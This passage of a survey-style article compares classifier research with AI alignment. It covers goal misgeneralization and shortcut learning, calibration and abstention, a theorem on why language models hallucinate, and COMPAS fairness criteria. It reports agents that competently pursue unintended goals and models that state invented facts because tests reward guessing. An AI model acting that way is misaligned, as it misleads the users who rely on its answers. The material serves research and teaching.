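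An appendix accordingly lists image classifiers as cases. One was meant to detect tumours but detected rulers in the images instead. Another was meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but detected which hospital had taken them. A third was deliberately trained on pictures in which every wolf was in snow, and it labelled an animal a wolf if the picture contained snow and a husky otherwise.

Langosco and colleagues use a narrower definition, limited to reinforcement learning. It compares two explanations of an agent's behaviour. On one, the system is an agent pursuing some reward function R, and on the other, it is a "device" that merely follows some fixed policy d. Each explanation assigns a probability to the observed sequence of states and actions, τ:

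p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

where η is the prior weight given to each reward function or policy. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns little reward in the new setting while the agent explanation, on average, makes its behaviour more probable. The researchers computed both quantities in a small grid world. A policy that walked reliably to the goal's old location had a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent. One that had memorized a route, and got stuck when it started elsewhere, had a probability of 0.07. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

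They restrict the definition to reinforcement learning because goals and capabilities can be formally separated there. Roughly, a capability is an understanding of how the environment responds to actions, and a goal corresponds to a reward function. They find the two hard to separate in supervised learning, where the system has only inputs and labels.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the oldest and narrowest account. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Inner misalignment, in the narrow sense, requires such a system. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to search for red things. Whether such a search would amount to an intention is a separate question.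 According to the paper, neural networks that classify images are not, in general, optimizers.

| Definition | What it requires | Does the ruler-finding classifier qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| *Goal Misgeneralization* | Behaviour that solves an unintended task, plus the capability for the intended one | Yes, if quick tuning would make it judge lesions |
| Langosco and colleagues | Low reward, and behaviour that a reward function explains better than a fixed policy does | No, because it isn't a reinforcement learning agent |
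| Hubinger and colleagues | Internal search guided by an unintended objective | No, unless it happens to run such a search |

### Does every classifier have a goal?

The obvious objection to the broad definition is that every classifier is perfect at the task of returning the labels it returns. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about behaviour in general, observing that a bottle cap can be said to optimize the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, though we learn nothing about the cap by describing it this way.

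*Goal Misgeneralization* guards against this by requiring a non-trivial task on which the model gets a near-optimal score. "Find the ruler" qualifies. Someone who had never seen the network could use this task to predict what the network would do with a ruler pasted onto a photograph of healthy skin, but they could predict the same thing from the older description, that the network relies on rulers.

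The goal description also fits badly when a classifier relies only partly on a shortcut, which is common. A standard test is the Waterbirds dataset, which consists of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In about 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a classifier on this dataset and measured its accuracy for each combination of bird and background. In the worst group, where the background did not match the bird, the classifier was right 73.8% of the time. Because there are only two labels, its answer matched the background in the other 26.2%. Neither "classify the bird" nor "classify the background" describes this behavior well.

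Agents can be in-between cases too. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that collected both apples and shields, though only apples earned reward. It trained on games so short that monsters were nearly always around and shields nearly always useful. In longer games, it kept collecting too many shields after the monsters were gone, but it didn't ignore the apples. The researchers place its goal in the middle of a spectrum. For the Waterbirds classifier, however, an intermediate goal with a near-optimal score would have to be read off the classifier's own answers, picture by picture, which again comes close to the bottle cap case.

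### Features a classifier has but does not use

The capability clause gives the broad definition a better defence. It requires that the classifier could do the intended task after quick tuning, which researchers can test.

In one such test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained classifiers on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested them on ordinary pictures and on birds against plain grey. The table gives the accuracy for the worst group.

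| Training pictures with a matching background | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the classifier trained without mismatched pictures could recognize the birds once the background was removed. The network had learned the right features, but its last layer, which turns features into label scores, weighted the background too heavily. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the rest of the network fixed and trained a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. Across repeated runs, accuracy for the worst group in Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. In a dataset of celebrity faces, where classifiers of hair colour tend to fail on blond men, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell slightly, from 98.1% to 94.2%.

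Another of their experiments shows that the clause can separate classifiers that behave alike. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half, which determined the label. In training, the top always matched the label. In the worst group, where the halves disagreed, the classifiers scored 0%, so they followed the easy digit every time. A new last layer could still recover the right answer with high accuracy when the bottom half was a handwritten 7 or 9, but not when it was a photograph of a car or a truck. By the broad definition, the first classifier shows goal misgeneralization and the second lacks the capability.

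A clinic could repair the first kind of lesion classifier with a few well-chosen photographs and a new last layer, but the second kind would need much more training. The difference also casts doubt on whether the image classifiers listed in the appendix of *Goal Misgeneralization* belong there. The appendix gives the capability in every case as "image feature detection", which doesn't show that the X-ray model could have detected pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues think it made reasonably good predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all". If so, it fails the capability clause and should be removed from the list.

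The Waterbirds network had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so some of its knowledge of birds may have come from there. The networks in the digit experiments had no such pretraining. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no improvement from retraining when the groups were as unbalanced in the new data as in the old. The benefit came mainly from better balance, so the tuning data have to show which of the available features the designers want.

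So the objection is right that "goal" adds little to "shortcut" when the system is a classifier. But the definition still adds something, because its capability clause separates a classifier that could do the intended task from one that never learned how.

### Whether generative models take fewer shortcuts

If shortcuts came from discriminative training, classifiers might need a concept that generative models would not need. Geirhos and colleagues partly support this idea, pointing out that a discriminative model can rely on any feature that separates the classes.

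Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether generative classifiers rely less on shortcuts. Their classifiers, like the label-first ones that Kasa and colleagues trained, pick the label that makes the input most probable. For a photograph of a bird, this requires modeling the bird as well as the background. The generative classifiers beat the discriminative ones on all five benchmarks with a distribution shift. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for a standard classifier. (This baseline is far below the one in Kirichenko and colleagues' study, probably because Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch.) On tissue slides from a new hospital, accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 78.3%. For toxic comments, though, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4% while accuracy on the original distribution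 fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

Li and colleagues attribute the generative method's advantage to its preference for features that predict the label consistently. In a simplified setting, the method lost its lead when they made the intended feature noisier. The preference would probably not help in the ruler archive, where the ruler is the most consistent feature. A model trained without any photographs of benign lesions with rulers will assign such a photograph a very low probability under the label "benign".

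Language models can also learn shortcuts, even though they are generative. Li and colleagues note that when a language model answers a question, it predicts the answer from the question, which is the discriminative approach. *Goal Misgeneralization* includes an example with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the computer first asked for the values of two unknowns. The model then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Every example in the prompt had included at least one question, just as every malignant photograph had included a ruler.

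### What a goal adds for an agent

Knowing an agent's goal lets us predict what it will do when something gets in its way, which knowing its shortcut does not. The CoinRun agent jumped over obstacles and dodged monsters in levels it had never seen, while heading to the wrong place. Suppose the lesion agent has learned to get biopsies for patients with rulers in their photographs, and the booking system rejects its request. If it then tries a referral, and after that a second photograph, the goal of getting this patient a biopsy explains the whole sequence. The classifier only returns a label, so there is no such sequence to explain.

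Langosco and colleagues also warn that a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incapable one. The anti-expert experiment is a small example, since moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1 and following the partner earned much less. Classifiers can also do worse than chance. The ruler rule gets 0% when the rulers are reversed, and the classifiers that followed the easy digit also got 0%. Agents differ in that each action changes the situation in which they take the next, whereas a classifier makes at most one error per photograph.

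A model's outputs can start to affect its later inputs when the model is put in a new role. Wen and colleagues discuss driving systems that learn, much as a classifier does, to predict a human driver's action from recent camera images. Human drivers act smoothly, so the next action is nearly always the same as the last, and many networks learn to copy it. These networks score well on recorded drives. On the road, however, each output influences the next input, so a car that has stopped may keep copying that action and never start again. The shortcut affects the car's later situation, as an agent's actions would, but it is hardly a goal, since the car isn't competently pursuing anything.

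CoinRun contains a closer parallel to a reward model. The agent was trained together with a "critic", which only estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference, so it had learned a shortcut, as any scoring model might. But training used its scores to shape the agent's behaviour. This favours the view that an alignment concept depends on a system's role, although the transfer wasn't exact, since the critic gave its highest value to the position just before the wall and the agent ran through the wall.

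### Remedies that work in both fields

Shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization have the same cause, so remedies for one also apply to the other. The simplest is to include training examples where the intended and unintended rules give different results. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour.

Ordinary training may not correct a wrong goal if the situations that reveal it are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 of every 1,000 mazes, and that returns range from 0 to 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.001 on average. If training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may well stop with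 a mouse that behaves this way. In general, when the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere is no larger than this tolerance, some policy that pursues the wrong goal meets the stopping criterion.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' alternative is to train against an adversary that chooses mazes to maximize regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the return the mouse gets. For the corner-running mouse, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese outside the corner, and regret could rise from 0.001 to as much as 1. They prove that a policy within 0.01 of the best possible result against such an adversary is also within 0.01 of optimal on any mixture of the available mazes.

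In practice, the adversary is imperfect. Ordinary training failed in two of three environments unless about 10% of the mazes were revealing. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% were revealing. The best of them, which could calculate regret exactly, worked in every environment with as few as 1 in 100,000. But in the most complex environment, where the mouse had to collect keys and open chests, a version of the same method that estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

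Research on classifiers had already produced a similar method, Group DRO, which gives more weight in training to whichever group currently has the highest loss. In a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, it reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. Group DRO needs someone to label the groups first, whereas the adversary searches for revealing cases itself. Classifier training might also benefit from using regret. If one group consists of photographs too blurred to classify, its loss will stay high whatever the classifier does, and Group DRO will keep giving it extra weight. The group's regret would be low, however, because no classifier could do better.

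Wen and colleagues used one method for both kinds of system. They gave the network a rough first guess, computed only from the part of the input that ought to matter. For pictures of animals, that part was the foreground. For driving, it was the latest camera frame, which contains no record of the previous action. They report that the method outperformed several established ones on image classification, simulated robot control and simulated driving.

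Their method uses knowledge about the task that isn't in the labels. Reweighting and adversaries need at least one case where the two rules disagree, or a way to create one. When the cheese was always in the corner of the maze, the regret-based methods failed too, unless the adversary could edit a maze to move the cheese. In the ruler archive, the two rules agree on all 1,000 photographs, so the clinic would have to photograph some malignant lesions without a ruler, or crop the rulers out.

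## Calibration, abstention and hallucination

Even with better labels and features, some photographs of lesions will remain ambiguous, so a system has to express its uncertainty and sometimes give no answer. Decades ago, statisticians worked out how a classifier should do both. Language models face a similar choice when a user asks for a fact they don't know, and they often invent an answer. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and a theorem from 2025 traces them to ordinary classification errors.

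### Calibrated scores

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. The standard example, from the statistician A. P. Dawid, is a weather forecaster: of the days with a forecast of 30%, about 30% should turn out rainy. The lesion classifier that uses only the border is calibrated on the clinic's archive, because 80 of the 170 lesions it scores at 0.47 were malignant. (A score can be calibrated for all patients together but not for each group of patients.)

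The Brier score rates a single forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.47 scores (0.47 − 1)² ≈ 0.281 if the lesion is malignant and 0.47² ≈ 0.221 if it is benign. If the true probability is 0.47, the expected score is 0.47 × 0.281 + 0.53 × 0.221 ≈ 0.249. Reporting 0.9 instead would worsen it to 0.434. In general, if the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p,

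expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The reported probability affects only the first part, which is zero when p = q. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, as it does here, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for both classifiers and language models, is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what occurred.

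Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. A classifier that gave every lesion 0.10, the malignancy rate in the archive, would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing whom to refer. Its Brier score would be 0.090, compared with 0.062 for the border classifier, which is equally well calibrated but separates the cases better.

### The reject option

A classifier with a reject option can decline to give a label, for example by passing a photograph of a skin lesion to a dermatologist. In 1970, C. K. Chow derived the best rule for when to decline. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. Answering with the most probable label has an expected loss of 1 minus that label's probability, so the classifier should answer only if that probability is above 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives this rule for any number of classes. With two classes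 and c = 0.2, the classifier should call a lesion malignant if the probability of malignancy is above 0.8, call it benign if that probability is below 0.2, and otherwise decline to answer.

The border classifier would then reject all 170 irregular lesions and call the 830 regular ones benign. Its coverage, the share of cases it answers, would be 83%, and its selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, would be 20/830, or 2.4%. If it always had to pick the likelier label, it would call every lesion benign and be wrong about 10% of them. Researchers call this approach selective classification. (The example treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which no clinic would.)

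The same rule can be written as a marking scheme. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and an error loses L points. Someone who is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering, which is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L). To make the break-even point equal to a chosen threshold t, the examiner therefore sets

L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A person who is 75% sure then expects 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points from answering. Someone who is 90% sure expects to gain 0.6 points, and someone who is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6. This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − t = 0.25, because abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 4 points less.

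The rule doesn't need exact probabilities, only scores that fall on the right side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether a score is 0.88 or 0.96, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. But according to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), earlier work by Fumera and colleagues found that Chow's rule does badly when the probability estimates are substantially wrong. Under the 3-point penalty, a classifier that reports 90% confidence on cases it gets right 60% of the time would answer all of them and lose an average of 0.6 points on each.

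### From classifying texts to generating them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues' theorem starts from a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E. The training data contain only valid texts, so the model's errors can't be copied from the data. They then define a classification problem called Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples come from the training distribution and are labeled "valid", and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random from E.

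Any language model can serve as a classifier for this problem, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to call a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The theorem relates the model's two uses:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- **err** is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the same model misclassifies.
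- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own texts have a probability above 1/|E| and how often texts from the training distribution do.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. In the first, the classifier accepts an error as valid. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test examples, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

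Suppose the classifier rejects valid texts that make up a share s of the training distribution, and therefore s/2 of the test examples. The model must then generate texts from below the threshold with a probability within δ of s. The valid texts among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make δ small. If the model produced texts above the threshold too often or too rarely, scaling the probabilities of those texts down or up would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum.

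### Birthdays and facts seen once

A second version of the theorem covers questions and their answers. Here the ratio |V|/|E| is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.005.

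Suppose 80% of the questions are about people whose birthdays the model has memorized, 20% are about people who never appeared in its training data, and birthday questions always get a date in the text it is trained to imitate. A calibrated model gives each date for an unknown person a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. Used as a classifier, it rejects every date for these people, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies half of the examples about them and none of the others, which makes err_iiv 0.1. The table compares this model with one that always answers "I don't know" about the unknown people.

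| | Guesses a date | Answers "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 · err_iiv | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Ratio of valid to wrong answers | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| δ | 0 | 0.200 |
| Lower bound on errors | 0.195 | none (below 0) |
| Actual error rate | 0.199 | 0 |

The bound is almost exact for the guessing model. The other model makes no errors, which the theorem allows when δ is large. Its δ is large because it answers "I don't know" to a fifth of the questions, and that answer never appears in the text it is trained to imitate.

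An earlier result gives a way to estimate how many facts a model has never seen. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a sample concern people it mentions only once, then about 20% of new statements from the same source will concern people it doesn't mention at all. For arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, Kalai and Vempala show that a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to cover questions and abstentions. With N training examples of which a share sr are such one-off facts, it holds with at least 99% probability that

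err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The third term needs a lot of data to become negligible. With sr = 0.2 and δ = 0, the bound is about 18% for birthdays if N is 100 million and 8% if N is a million. With 10,000 examples it is empty.

The result fits the observation that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since texts mention most capitals many times. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that Miao and Kearns varied the novelty of the training data in simulations and found that hallucination followed the prediction. But models have also invented many references to books and articles, even though texts usually cite real ones more than once. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to another cause of classification error, a model that represents the facts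 poorly.

Their simplest case of a poor model is one that predicts each word from the previous two. It can't reliably predict whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" came too early. If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues also list distribution shift and false statements in the training data, which are familiar problems for classifiers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares predicting arbitrary facts to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays, a task at which any image classifier would fail.

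### Whether deployed systems must hallucinate

The theorem's bound is informative only when δ is small, which is plausible for a base model, one that has only been through pretraining. Companies train their chatbots further and often let them search the web, so the theorem doesn't prove that chatbots will always invent facts. Kalai and colleagues accept this limit and point out that a system that answers only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The inequality still holds for such a system, but δ is so large that the bound is uninformative.

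The bound has further limits even for base models. The ratio combines the largest number of valid answers to any question with the smallest number of wrong ones, so a single yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, makes the bound vacuous. The theorem can therefore be informative for a set of questions about birthdays, or about citations, but not for everything people ask a chatbot. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions. *Innovation* (2026) shows that a version of the Kalai–Vempala bound also becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

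The theorem explains why a model that imitates text well will state falsehoods even if its training data contained none, but not why later training, which could teach the model to say "I don't know", has not removed them.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test their models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which is the marking scheme above with L = 0 and therefore t = 0. A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. However unsure the model is, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Web search doesn't change this, because the model still does better by guessing whenever the search fails. Of ten influential tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only a little.

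*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, but if a correct answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0 and an error lost 3, GPT-5-mini would average −0.46 points per question and o4-mini −2.10. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy, which shows that developers can resist the pressure to reward guessing.

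They propose "open rubric" tests, which state the penalty in the question. The arithmetic is Chow's, but giving the system the threshold before it answers is new. A clinic can store a classifier's scores and apply any threshold afterwards. A chat model's text usually comes without a score, so the threshold has to go into the prompt. Ideally, the model would then answer exactly those questions on which its chance of being right is above the threshold t, for every t. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An auditor can check it by comparing the model's correct answers and errors at different thresholds.

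In February 2026, four models were tested on SimpleQA with and without a simple check for hallucination. With the check, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent.

| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, no check | Same score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
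| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would drop the check if they looked only at accuracy, but keep it if they used the stated penalty. An unstated penalty of 1 also favoured the check for all four models, so much of the effect comes from penalizing errors, whether or not the models are told about the penalty. Stating the penalty also changed the answers, raising GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. None of the models was close to behavioural calibration. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

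### What calibration means for text

Chow's rule thus carries over to language models with little change. Calibration is harder to transfer because the word refers to more than one property. In the theorem, a calibrated model matches the text it learned from. For a user, it is more important that the model's confidence matches its chance of being right. The birthday model that answers "I don't know" is calibrated only in the second sense. This is why Kalai and colleagues can write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated" without recommending overconfidence.

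A classifier has one score for each label, but a language model can express the same claim in many ways. Suppose a model gives "7 March" a probability of 0.25, "March 7th" 0.25, "the seventh of March" 0.2 and "9 May" 0.3. The most probable text is "9 May", although the model gives 7 March a total probability of 0.7. A model using Chow's rule with t = 0.6 would abstain if it applied the rule to texts, but would answer 7 March if it applied the rule to claims. For this reason, Kalai and Vempala define calibration over pieces of information instead of tokens. They note that old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated token by token but still produced mostly gibberish.

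Someone therefore has to decide which texts count as the same claim. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) suggests comparing a sample of a model's outputs with a reference distribution for the task, but concedes that the result depends on how one defines that distribution.

It is also unclear how to measure a language model's confidence. Its token probabilities can disagree with the confidence expressed in its answer ("I'm 90% sure"). Good verbal calibration also doesn't prevent hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would have no calibration error if it got every answer wrong and always reported 0% confidence.

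Agreement between repeated answers is a third possible measure, but it misses consistent mistakes. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested a filter that blocked answers if they varied between attempts, changed when the question was reworded, or had little overlap with the supplied text. When two supplied texts contradicted each other, GPT-4o consistently repeated the claim from one of them, and seven of ten such answers got through. Ten questions is a tiny sample, but these checks have no way to catch a wrong answer that is consistent and matches a supplied text.

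Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, can also change calibration. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that the pretrained model's probabilities were well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 was in effect a classifier with four labels in those tests. The tests show that training a model for something else can make its probabilities a less reliable guide to its accuracy, but they don't measure calibration over claims in free text.

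### Learning when to abstain

Developers can train the answering model to abstain, or train a separate classifier to decide which answers to release. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. A correct answer earned 1 − t, an error lost t, and abstaining earned 0. This is the earlier marking scheme rescaled.

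For the first approach, they used reinforcement learning in four variants. For the second, they left the answering model unchanged and trained a copy of it as a "selector" on 8,000 of its answers, each marked right or wrong. This makes the selector close to a real Is-It-Valid classifier. A simpler filter used the probability the original model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true, rescaled using 500 further questions so that it was calibrated. The table gives results averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. All the training and rescaling used questions from TriviaQA, not NQ-Open.

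| Method | Coverage, TriviaQA | Errors among answers, TriviaQA | Mean score, TriviaQA | Mean score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Never answering | 0% | none | 0 | 0 |

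On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than the filter, and fewer of them were wrong. Much of the gain came at the higher threshold, where the filter released only 2 answers across 2,000 questions and the selector released about 420. The grading required an exact match with a reference answer. A human reviewer, aided by ChatGPT, checked 150 responses and judged that 40 of those marked wrong were right. Correcting these grades hardly changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA.

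The differences between the reinforcement learning variants varied too much from run to run to show that any change helped. Terven and colleagues describe one possible difficulty. The method compares several responses to the same question. If none of them is an abstention, raising t lowers every reward by the same amount, so the higher penalty for errors doesn't affect training. Each run also used only 504 questions, so the experiment doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning can teach abstention.

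On NQ-Open, no method did better than never answering. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the filter did, but at the 0.65 threshold 45.7% of the answers it released were wrong, more than the 35% it could get wrong without losing points. The selector was trained only on TriviaQA, so this is the usual problem of distribution shift.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for better information inside the answering model. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, including some that had no answer or too little information to answer. Just before each model produced its first token, they took its highest score for a token that begins an answer and subtracted its highest score for one that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure". On average, this difference was larger for a random answerable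 question than for a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time. However, the models leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

The researchers traced this preference to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the network. Components in earlier layers made an answer more likely, and later ones counteracted this, often too weakly. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did, and it also improved decisions on question sets it had not been trained on. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the failure is one of control, not knowledge. That may hold for questions with a false premise or a missing document, where the input itself shows the problem. It is less clear for a question about an unfamiliar birthday, which looks the same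 whether or not the model has seen the date.

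## Group fairness and whose judgement counts

A score can be calibrated overall and still mislead about particular groups. Suppose equal numbers of men and women score 0.3 on the lesion classifier, and 20% of these men and 40% of these women have cancer. The score matches the overall rate of 30%, but a doctor who trusts it will overestimate the men's risk and underestimate the women's.

Researchers who study classifiers have turned complaints about group fairness into exact criteria, and have proved that a system usually can't meet all of them. They have also asked whose labels a classifier should learn when annotators disagree. Alignment researchers now ask a similar question about whose preferences a system should learn.

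### Three criteria from one table

COMPAS, a program developed by the American company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide which defendants to release before trial. The counts below come from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* by ProPublica, an American news organization. Its reporters followed 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants for two years, treating any score above 4 as "higher risk" and a new arrest as reoffending.

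| | Rated low risk | Rated higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black, not rearrested | 990 | 805 |
| Black, rearrested | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, not rearrested | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, rearrested | 461 | 505 |

*Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires the program to rate the same share of each group as higher risk, regardless of what the defendants later do.

*Equalized odds* requires the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) to be the same in each group. The FPR is the share of people with no new arrest whom the program rated higher risk. The FNR is the share of rearrested people whom it rated low risk.

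*Calibration within groups* requires people with the same rating to have the same rate of rearrest, whichever group they belong to. A weaker version, predictive parity, requires this only of people rated higher risk. Their rate of rearrest is the positive predictive value (PPV).

| Criterion | Quantity compared | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share rated higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
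| Equalized odds | False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Equalized odds | False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Calibration within groups | Rearrests among those rated higher risk (PPV) | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Calibration within groups | Rearrests among those rated low risk | 35.0% | 28.8% |

COMPAS misses demographic parity and equalized odds by a wide margin but comes fairly close to calibration. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found it approximately calibrated on the full ten-point scale.

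### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated higher risk, while white defendants were more often wrongly rated low risk. Northpointe replied that the right test was predictive parity, which COMPAS passed. ProPublica answered that the scores might be useful to judges but looked very different to the defendants whom COMPAS had wrongly marked as future criminals.

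Both sides could accept the same counts and still disagree, because they divided them differently. Northpointe asked how often people with a given rating reoffend, which is what a judge who knows the rating wants to know. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a bad rating anyway.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in building the dataset inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A stricter cutoff doesn't remove the gap either. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

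### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe's criterion and ProPublica's are incompatible whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. Take n people, of whom a share p (the base rate) reoffend. The program correctly flags pn(1 − FNR) of them. Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of false flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)n people who don't reoffend gives

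FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

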